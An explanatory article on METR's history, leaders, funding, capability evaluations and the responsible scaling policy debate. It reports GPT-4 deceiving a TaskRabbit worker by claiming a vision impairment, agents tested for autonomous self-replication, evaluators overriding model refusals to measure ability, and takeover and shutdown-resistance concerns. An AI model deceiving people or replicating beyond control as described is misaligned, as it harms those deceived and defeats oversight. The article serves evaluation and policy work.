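# METR: its leaders, its origin as ARC Evals, and responsible scaling policies

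## How ARC Evals became METR, and who leads it

METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies whether the companies building the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. It tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews what companies publish about the risks of their models. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), and it became an independent organisation in December 2023.

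Most of this work concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove the safeguards its developer added.

### Why test for dangerous abilities

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In July 2024 Barnes explained to the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, how her team builds one. The team starts with a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen, and works out what an AI would have to do in that story. It then turns those activities into tasks that a computer can run repeatedly. Each step loses some realism, since nobody can let a model commit actual crimes to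 test whether it can. But a test based on a threat model is more useful than an ordinary exam. Barnes pointed out that a medical exam predicts fairly well how good a doctor a person will be, but is much worse at predicting how well a model would do the job.

To justify testing, ARC Evals argued on its 2023 website that AI could change the world quickly and that nobody can predict exactly when or how, so waiting to see whether dangers appear is not good enough. It added that a company should not decide alone whether to build or release a model that brings a significant risk of global catastrophe. If tests show that a model plainly cannot survive and spread without human help, its developer also has a simple argument, which outsiders can check, that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Once the model is no longer plainly incapable of this, the developer needs a different argument,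 for example that its security is strong enough to contain the model.

### From OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center

Barnes worked in the AI industry before she turned to evaluations. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws, which researchers use to forecast how much a model will improve as they train it with more computing power. At OpenAI she helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before release. She also studied scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI work they cannot easily judge themselves. In one such method, debate, copies of a model argue with each other and a person rules on small sub-questions instead of the whole answer. She left OpenAI in 2022 to start the project that became METR, according to TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2026).

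Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, had set up ARC to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. ARC's other research was mostly theoretical, and ARC Evals worked largely apart from it. Christiano advised the project, as did Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. METR later described its years at ARC as an incubation. Both groups worried that AI systems might come to pursue goals at odds with a thriving civilisation. ARC's theorists looked for ways to prevent this, while Barnes's team studied whether a model with such goals would be capable of doing much damage.

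### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of the model. The testers could not fine-tune it, or train it further to improve its performance on the tasks. In preliminary experiments, these versions were ineffective at replicating on their own. In one exercise that became famous, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

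The fuller account came out that August. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A system has this capacity to the extent that it can do four things without human help:

- earn an income, whether legally as a freelancer or illegally through cybercrime;
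- turn that income, or anything else it controls, into more computing power;
- install its own weights on new machines and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and switch to another.

The definition does not require a model to steal its own weights from its developer, because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone else had already stolen them. They worried that once a system could run thousands or millions of copies of itself outside human control for years, it would become very hard to put a limit on the harm.

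A language model by itself only produces text, so the team built agents. A controlling program, which researchers call scaffolding, gave the model a goal and a list of available actions. At each step the model could reason in writing and then choose an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carried out the action, added the result to the text the model saw, and prompted the model for the next action. Three of the four agents ran on GPT-4, including one on a pre-release version, and the fourth ran on Claude.

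Each agent attempted twelve tasks. The easiest was to find a password on a computer. Harder ones included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-source language model on a rented server. One of the hardest was a complete phishing attack on a real Harvard student, who had consented. Human overseers reviewed actions that could affect the outside world, and arranged to intercept any phishing email and answer in the student's place. When an agent refused a task by writing that it could not complete it, they replaced that sentence with one saying it would make a plan, because they wanted to measure ability, not willingness.

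The agents succeeded in only nine of the 48 runs. All four found the password, at least one completed each of three other simple tasks, and none completed the other eight tasks. In the phishing test, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched the wrong person, someone with the same name as the target, then built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting. The Claude agent, told to make sure that its own controlling program would always restart, issued a command that would have shut the program down if it had been running on that machine.

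Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA. They had picked tasks that they thought were easier than ARA, so an agent that fails most of them is very unlikely to manage ARA itself. However, an agent that passed all twelve might still be incapable of ARA.

It also does not carry over to other agents built on the same models, as the team admitted, because better scaffolding or fine-tuning could produce a much stronger agent from the same weights. There was a hint of this in the results. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version. The team also warned that, without further tests during training, its tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, trained with perhaps a hundred times the effective computing power. Barnes (2023), in *ARC Evals new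 report*, presented the work as a pilot study.

Later experience with GPT-4 gave the result some support. Barnes told Filan that before the model's release her team had forecast how quickly the public would find abilities the testers had missed, and that fewer turned up than the team had expected. She still did not think anyone could rule out a trick that would make GPT-4 far more capable.

### Independence and changes at the top

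ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC in the coming months and become a standalone organisation, according to METR's *Updates*. The stated reason was that its incubation period at ARC was ending. A week later it published its proposal for responsible scaling policies, under which developers state in advance which abilities they can handle safely. On 4 December it took the name METR.

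Emma Abele helped to set up the new nonprofit. She had joined in March 2023 as chief of staff, with a background in fluid mechanics and education. In *Emma Abele*, METR credits her with growing and managing the team. On 26 April 2024 METR announced that Abele, by then its president, would become executive director and that Barnes would become head of research. Abele went on leave in February 2025 but remains an adviser and board member, according to a later METR biography. By the summer of 2025 Barnes was chief executive. METR's updates include no announcement of Barnes's return to leading METR, so the exact date and the reason are unclear, though Abele's leave is an obvious possible reason.

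Chris Painter, previously METR's policy director, is now its president. He held the title by 30 September 2026, when METR published his written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents. According to METR's *Chris Painter*, his job centres on governments and AI companies. Earlier he was a fellow at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and before that he applied machine learning to medicine and biotechnology.

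### Barnes's views on AI risk

In the 2024 interview, Barnes summed up METR's mission as making sure that dangerous AI does not take the world by surprise. She suspected that people were using only a small fraction of what existing models could do. A year later she was blunter. She told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and the world's most pressing problems, that people should be "very alarmed" and that it would not surprise her if AI systems that could improve themselves arrived within two years.

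She also argued that a 1% chance of an AI takeover is too high, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. If a takeover has a 1% chance of happening, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, or eight million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive. In return, the world gets the benefits of AI somewhat sooner, since a slower and more careful approach would still deliver them later. Barnes expected most people to refuse that trade. She also cares about future people, so she would set the limit lower still.

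The argument is weakest on the harm that delay would do. Someone who thinks that advanced AI would save millions of lives a year, or that going slower would do little to reduce the danger, will weigh the risks and benefits differently. Barnes accepted that a company might have reasons to trade some safety for speed, such as fear of what an authoritarian state would do with the technology. She thought that people at the companies mostly behave reasonably given the pressures on them, but that by the standards of humanity in general the companies are being "extremely irresponsible". She said that at OpenAI she had known many colleagues who, if asked the right series of questions, would put the chance of their work leading to human extinction at 10% or 20%, but "it just wasn't really connecting."

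While developing what became responsible scaling policies, Barnes and her colleagues imagined keeping the total risk of catastrophe below 1%, which meant perhaps 0.1% for any single release. By 2025 she no longer thought the world was on track for that, and she saw more value in basic precautions that might cut the risk from 30% to 20%. She put the odds of things broadly going well at "something like 50/50", counting gradual failures as well as outright disaster among the bad outcomes.

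In May 2026 she went further in a public statement, which the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2026) quotes at length in *The situation we are in*. She wrote that developers were probably on track to build systems capable of causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, "quite possibly within the next few years". She added that models regularly violated their users' intentions, and that security was probably too weak to stop adversaries from stealing dangerous models. She said, as an expert, that experts do not have the matter under control, despite what some people assume, and that a reasonable civilisation would go much more slowly.

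One serious disagreement is about speed. Much of Barnes's alarm depends on AI taking over AI research and so accelerating itself. A listener asked, through Wiblin, whether the results might be underwhelming because the bottleneck is computing power, not labour. An automated researcher still has to wait for its experiments to run. Barnes agreed that computing power is a key constraint, and that it would become a tighter one as automated researchers used some of the supply. But she thought cheap labour could make the supply go further, because automated workers could write more efficient code, prepare better training data and cancel unpromising experiments early. She gave a small example from a test of writing faster code for AI chips. Published results had shown models achieving speed-ups of a few per cent at most. After four weeks of work by one METR researcher, models were doubling the speed,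 at a cost of around $30 where a human expert would charge hundreds. This supports her view for coding problems that a computer can score automatically. She acknowledged that research that is harder to score may be different, and she wondered why companies were not already buying more of this labour if it was worth so much.

Other sceptics doubt METR's measurements. METR is best known for a graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. TIME reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months since 2023. Critics object that the tasks come only from software engineering and that a 50% success rate is far too low for many real jobs. They also cite METR's own 2025 study, in which AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down. Barnes replied that the two findings conflict less than they seem to, because people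 can overrate today's AI and still underestimate where the trend leads. This reply fairly answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't settle how far the graph applies outside software.

### Funding

ARC Evals started with modest funding. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, recommended a grant of $220,000 from its public fund, according to Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*. The first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that went to METR's part of the project.

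METR's next funding increase was larger. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. In her May 2026 statement, Barnes called METR "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. On 14 August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, nearly five times the roughly $15 million it had said the three lines of work could use. This money is pledged and may arrive over several years.

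None of METR's funding comes from AI companies. Its donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction.

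METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as significant. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of a model. METR uses them for engineering and research as well as evaluations. No company can threaten to cut METR's budget, but each can still decide how much of its unreleased work METR sees.

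## The 2023 proposal of responsible scaling policies

On 26 September 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which proposed how developers should respond when an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous. In an RSP, a developer states what level of AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until those measures improve. "Scaling" here includes improving models through better tools, prompts and fine-tuning, as well as training with more computing power.

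ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the content and design of the idea. It thanked Karnofsky and Painter for help with framing and language.

### How an RSP would handle bioweapons

ARC Evals thought a good RSP should have five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. One of its examples, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, shows how they fit together. Few people now have the expertise to build a weapon that might cause a pandemic, but a future model might supply it by guiding a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work.

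The developer first sets a limit, the level of capability at which continuing would be unsafe. ARC Evals offered sample wording, which Simeon Campos quoted a month later in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). Under this wording, a model would cross the limit if its step-by-step help let most people with any life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as people with specialised PhDs can without AI.

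Before anyone, including its own staff, uses such a model, the developer has to make sure that users cannot get help with bioweapons from it, for example by training the model to refuse, monitoring requests or restricting access. The developer also needs security good enough to stop malicious people from stealing the weights, because a thief could remove the refusals.

Evaluation means testing models often enough to catch warning signs before a model reaches the limit. If a model does reach it, a developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that cannot protect the weights must secure them as well as possible and build no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. A developer that can do both may continue, and ARC Evals expected there to be good reasons to do so, since the same capabilities would probably help medical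 research.

Accountability covers what outsiders need to trust the rest of the policy. They should be able to check that the developer ran the tests and acted on the results, and to criticise the policy. The developer should not change the policy hastily or in secret, since otherwise it could raise the limit after a model had crossed it.

ARC Evals treated a second example, autonomous replication and adaptation, similarly. It also considered models that could cause human extinction, and models that could hasten the development of such models by automating AI research. Adequate protections against these might require major scientific advances, and an RSP might commit the developer to pause indefinitely until those advances were made.

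### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September, but the idea came from ARC Evals, as Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. ARC Evals had therefore helped to shape the first of the policies that it would later compare.

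Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, plainly poses no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic took "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to replicate by itself. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

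Anthropic promised to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The tests were meant to trigger early, when effective compute would still have to grow sixfold before the model became dangerous. A model that stayed just below the trigger at one test would therefore still be within the safety margin at the next, after fourfold growth. This works only if Anthropic has put the trigger in the right place and capabilities do not jump suddenly between tests.

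If a test triggered and the protections for the next level were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause and investigate. If the alarm was false, it would improve the test. If the model was close to the next level, it would keep training paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

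Before an ASL-3 model could be released, world-class experts would also have to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get seriously useful help from it, and fail. A staff member would report to the board every quarter on how well the company was following the policy, and any change to the policy would need the board's approval. Christiano welcomed this but also wanted effective independent oversight.

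Anthropic aimed to make it unlikely that terrorists or criminal hackers could steal an ASL-3 model's weights, though a state could still do so at significant expense. This target was more modest than one reading of the ARC Evals example. ARC Evals had written that a developer should be confident that no malicious actor could steal the weights, but a few lines later it suggested that security against terrorists would be enough to continue deployment. A developer could therefore claim to meet the example even if a determined government could steal its weights.

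### The appeal to both sides

ARC Evals hoped that RSPs would appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry, because the two groups would not first have to agree on how dangerous AI will be. Development would stop if tests found dangerous capabilities and continue otherwise.

The argument holds only if the tests are accurate, as ARC Evals acknowledged. Missing a dangerous model exposes everyone to the harm that supporters of a moratorium fear, while repeated false alarms delay harmless work and will soon make the sceptics lose patience with the test. Making a test more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the two camps would still disagree about how sensitive it should be. ARC Evals also acknowledged that the science was very new and nobody could be sure of avoiding both errors.

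In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He explained in the comments that he was also assuming international regulation, and that the figure reflected the chance of getting clear evidence of danger before a catastrophe. The tests would have to return "unsafe" in more than 90% of the cases where a system really was unsafe, but they would not have to prove any system safe. If developers then dealt properly with every danger the tests caught, about a tenth of the risk would remain.

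A reader commenting on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called the tenfold claim "wild". The reader thought that 90% was too low a bar, that a higher bar would mean a longer pause, and that even a pause of several years might not be enough to make very advanced AI safe. After some discussion, the reader raised their estimate of the reduction from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. Most of the difference between this estimate and the tenfold claim came from disagreement about how much a long pause and far more safety research would help, which testing models cannot settle.

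In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy, distinguished tests of what a model could do if it tried from tests of what it would actually try to do. He thought that developers could test capabilities reliably, with fine-tuning and careful engineering, but nobody yet knew how to test reliably whether a model would, for example, resist being shut down. He wanted RSPs to state this limitation openly and to block the most powerful models until researchers understood their inner workings well enough to test for such behavior.

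In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, debated whether tests could stay reliable under commercial pressure. Habryka accepted that one could roughly identify the scale at which AI becomes dangerous. But he argued that a company that wants to continue will work hard to pass any test that would stop it, and that passing may then be weak evidence of safety. Greenblatt thought that testers could tell when the risk of catastrophe from a model rose above 1%, though 0.1% might be harder. He agreed that deciding when it was safe to resume was very tricky.

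Later events supported the doubters. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalled that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In such a "grey zone", a cautious company has reason to act on test results that would not persuade a sceptic. The promised agreement between the two camps therefore depends on that zone being short.

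### When rivals race ahead

ARC Evals saw that RSPs could backfire if careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed forward. It therefore suggested a clause that would let a developer keep scaling if it believed the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to keep working with governments towards limits on all developers, including itself.

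A developer using the clause would have to admit that its own scaling was no longer safe, and that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. ARC Evals said the developer should tell its employees, its board and state authorities, but did not explicitly require a public announcement.

Anthropic's exception was narrower. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help in the defence. It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

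Campos called the ARC Evals version the "white knight clause" and argued that it voided the commitment, because every AI company thinks of itself as one of the good ones and so could use it. He also saw little protection in having to tell the government, because a government alert enough to intervene would not have left the job to a company in the first place. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, criticised RSPs in the comments under Hubinger's post. He disliked how weak the commitments were, but thought it right for Anthropic to admit that it might have to break them if someone else was about to cause a catastrophe.

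The clause makes the promise to pause meaningless in a close race, when keeping it would hurt the developer most. The developer decides whether its rivals are dangerous enough, and whether it has lobbied hard enough, for the clause to apply. The developer must still run tests and tell employees and officials that its work is unsafe. The embarrassment of telling them could deter it, but only if it accepts that the clause applies.

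Karnofsky later wrote that he had never seen the policies as a way to get responsible companies to slow down alone. He had hoped they would push companies to improve their protections and give regulators something to build on. He also thought the clause had overestimated how clearly tests would reveal danger, and said he would now tone down its language about "unacceptably high" and immediate risks. Many readers had taken Anthropic's policy as a firm promise to stop, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The company has since moved away from such hard commitments.

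### The objections

Campos, who had been working on technical standards for AI, compared RSPs with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. An organisation following it decides how much risk is acceptable, searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each outcome is, and reduces the risk to the acceptable level. Nuclear regulators in the United States, for example, require reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. RSPs instead start with capabilities and do not specify an acceptable probability of disaster.

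Campos thought the policies were hard to enforce because they didn't state an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive by itself in the real world, which could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand. The bioweapons limit also left it unclear whether a model would be acceptable if it helped only 10% of life sciences graduates to build a weapon. Campos proposed that an independent panel of forecasters and risk experts estimate the yearly chance that various states would steal an ASL-3 model, and what might follow.

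Hubinger replied that he agreed current RSPs were insufficient, but that the real dispute was whether adopting them now would make better regulation easier to pass later. That is a fair point about strategy, but it does not answer the criticism. Campos conceded that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models, so any risk estimate for AI would rest heavily on expert guesses. But he said the nuclear industry had also begun estimating risks with very little data, and had improved with practice. Barnes and her colleagues had in mind a total risk below 1%, but ARC Evals did not put that figure in the September post. Publishing it would have given critics a definite standard for judging the policies.

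Critics also objected to the name. Habryka thought "responsible scaling" implied that scaling responsibly was clearly possible and that companies should keep scaling by default. He preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments". Greenblatt agreed that this was better, though it left out the protections. Campos suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments", and added that if the risk of extinction was 1%, "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate. Christiano largely conceded the point, accepting that the name might be wrong and that it was reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction were not being "responsible". He cared more that developers set out which protections each dangerous capability would require.

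Habryka also objected to the definition, arguing that a policy cannot specify what a developer is able to handle safely because that is a question of fact. Greenblatt proposed adding that the developer only claims this ability. This wording would make an RSP a statement that outsiders can dispute.

The most consequential objection was that voluntary policies would take the place of regulation or a pause. Wasil feared that policymakers would become too optimistic and accept weaker measures. He argued that the chances of a moratorium depend partly on what influential groups call realistic, so ARC Evals made one less likely by treating it as an extreme position.

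Hubinger answered that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask for that condition to be put in an RSP. He argued that "pause" by itself gave governments nothing specific to enact. He also thought that companies would give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, and that governments find it easier to act once most of an industry has accepted a standard. His argument depends on there being time to tighten the rules in several rounds. Campos doubted there would be, and expected companies to push for a weak version that policymakers could not tell from a strong one.

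Christiano partly agreed with the critics. He wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He thought a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered the production of computing hardware would reduce the risk more than RSPs could, but that it was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He thought a pause only in the West might backfire, because chips would accumulate and allow faster progress afterwards, and development would move to countries with laxer rules. He supported RSPs because he expected them to make regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made it less likely. Karnofsky said that autumn that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him. He backed RSPs partly because people who did not share his fears might support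 them too.

### What ARC Evals changed, and Barnes's view of a pause

ARC Evals edited the post on 26 October 2023, a month after publishing it. The original called RSPs one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major AI catastrophes. The new version made the narrower claim that wide adoption of high-quality RSPs would significantly reduce the risk compared with "business as usual". It added that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough and that ARC Evals did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

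ARC Evals also made smaller changes. It replaced the heading "A pragmatic middle ground" with "Broad appeal", which no longer presented supporters of a moratorium as one of two extremes. The summary now made the argument for both sides conditional on accurate tests. ARC Evals had originally called adopting an RSP "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would spot danger and react properly. In the new wording, adoption was "ideally" a signal of how likely the developer was to do so. ARC Evals kept the name and the clause about rivals.

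In a footnote, METR says readers had worried that people might mistakenly think RSPs could replace regulation, or that conditional pauses were as good as an immediate pause would be if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. METR adds that its staff had different opinions on this, and links to the views of Christiano and Barnes.

Barnes gave her own view in a comment on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. She agreed with almost all of Christiano's points, including that a single company or country could defend continuing to develop AI if it had a good enough plan for detecting danger. But she did not think continued development was sensible for the world as a whole. She thought there was perhaps a one in a thousand chance that the right scaffolding and fine-tuning could overcome the key limitations of the agents of the time. Given that chance, she wrote,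 she would not open-source current systems or scale them up if she were in charge of the world. So she wanted scaling to stop at once, while ARC Evals, which she had founded, was helping companies decide when to stop later. The two positions are compatible, since she had no power to stop scaling worldwide, but there was little sign of her view in the original post.

She also defended details of Anthropic's tests that her team had helped to draft. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, and testers should spend around $1,000 on computing for each task. Both rules make it harder to overlook a dangerous model. She also worried that critics would attack only the companies that published policies, which would teach the rest to say as little as possible. She asked critics of any company's RSP to name the prominent developers that had none, and to say that having none was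 worse.

### Three forecasts

ARC Evals ended its case for RSPs with three developments it thought were realistic to hope for. Within a few months, more than one developer would have adopted a reasonably strong first RSP. Outsiders would then compare the policies and look for weaknesses, while the developers learned from running their own tests and improving their protections. Eventually, more than one developer would have a strong RSP that had worked in practice, and regulators could draw on its methods and hire the people who had carried it out. ARC Evals did not expect laws simply to copy the companies' policies, because outsiders would probably demand more safety than developers had required of themselves.

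## How METR compared the companies' safety policies

Anthropic later recalled that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first. Each company named its policy differently, so METR calls them all frontier safety policies. Most are based on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have protection Y in place". The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold.

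### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks from its AI. Painter (2025) explained in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that this meant setting concrete capability thresholds and matching them with levels of security and other protections.

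By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a policy, according to METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI in China, Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The lack of a policy from any of the three Chinese signatories matters because companies often cite less careful rivals as a reason not to stop development.

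### What METR's comparisons show

METR published its first comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2024), in August 2024. It covered the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and METR updated it that November. In the March 2025 edition (METR, 2025), METR also discussed newer policies, including those of Magic, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA. The edition of 9 December 2025 (METR, 2025) covers all twelve and includes some companies' revised policies. It was still the latest edition in June 2026. METR keeps its index more up to date, and by November 2026 it had added every version of Anthropic's policy up to 3.4.

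METR picked nine elements that the policies tend to share, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. For each element, it quoted the relevant passages company by company and added related passages from European and Californian rules. A table lists which policies contain each element, but METR did not grade the policies.

All twelve policies had protections for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and seven addressed capability elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do so that tests do not underestimate it.

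Putting the passages side by side shows how the policies differ. For example, OpenAI judges how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Read literally, Meta's test could allow a dangerous model if other available tools were already as dangerous, whereas a test with a fixed baseline would flag it.

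Companies have moved away from the threat METR first tested for, autonomous replication and adaptation. In METR's table of the threats each company covers, only Magic lists it by name, while automated AI research has become a much more common entry. Painter made the same shift, because once AI can improve itself, a developer can no longer be confident about what else it will be able to do.

The table is weaker as a measure of safety. METR noted that Cohere and NVIDIA focus on risks in particular fields and not only on catastrophes. Cohere's policy covers malware and unlawful discrimination, yet the table marks its deployment protections "present", just as it does for a policy aimed at stopping bioweapons. METR's summary can also mislead a hurried reader, because it describes the policies as setting conditions for halting development, while the table lists such conditions for only eight of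 them. And a comparison of documents cannot show whether a company ran the tests it promised or would stop when it said it would.

### Three promises to stop

The eight companies with conditions for halting development were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere had neither. The eight companies' promises also differed a good deal from one another.

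Anthropic's policy was the broadest. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the policy as a public promise not to build or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without protections that keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". When a model reaches "High", OpenAI must secure it during development and add safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" when it creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse and other harm during development only for models at this second threshold, whether or not it plans to release them. Without adequate safeguards, OpenAI would presumably have to stop development, but the passages METR quotes on thresholds contain no explicit requirement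 to do so.

Meta does promise to stop if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, but its thresholds cover only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A model that automated AI research would not trigger the promise unless it also crossed one of those thresholds.

Each company judges for itself whether a risk is "acceptable", "sufficiently" minimised or impossible to mitigate. METR's table marks all three promises as present.

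### Painter on the hardest commitments

Painter helped companies write such promises. He had led METR's policy team for about two years when he gave his talk in February 2025. He said METR "directly advises and helps many companies" with their policies. He is now METR's president and an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Painter thought the policies had already changed how companies behave. An executive may see security as nice to have but unrelated to the product until, with a policy in place, they can see that a lack of security could delay the next model. The executive then hires people to work on security early. This was Painter's impression from working with companies, and he gave no figures.

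For the most dangerous capabilities, the "then" part of an if-then commitment may be impossible to carry out. Companies often use a security scale from RAND, whose third level is meant to keep out hacking groups without state backing. Higher levels are meant to keep out states, and experts disagree about whether, or for how long, a company can do that. Staffing is another obstacle. Some developers reach the frontier with fewer than thirty people, and one person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean taking the whole team off its research.

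The "if" was also getting harder to test. Developers usually showed that a model was safe by giving it harder and harder tasks until it failed. METR had built a set of AI research tasks, RE-Bench, that took human experts eight hours. Language models already did about as well as the experts had done in their first two hours. If models soon complete the hardest tasks that testers can devise, developers can no longer use failures as evidence of safety. Painter suggested basing some thresholds on how much a company's own staff use its models, or on reports of incidents. He also expected developers to rely more on monitoring and control, but worried that they would not be ready in time and would make "half-spirited" arguments that their models were incapable.

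He also called for outsiders with technical skill to review the tests. Otherwise a company could publish pages of results that nobody read closely enough to see whether they ruled anything out.

Painter also discussed the clause about rivals in the 2023 proposal. Companies were asking about that clause more often after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model. He thought it "quite likely" that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else had. If so, he wanted them to admit that they were no longer managing the risk adequately. Governments could then impose on every company the limits that each had said it would prefer but could not keep alone. He recalled that Google had said in its new framework that it would not follow the framework unilaterally, and he welcomed this because it made the coordination problem plain.

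### How Anthropic withdrew its promise

A year later Anthropic did roughly what Painter had predicted. In 2023 it had written that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its protections fell behind, a passage PC Gamer later quoted. Through 2024 and 2025 it kept this promise but loosened many of the rules around it, as recorded in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

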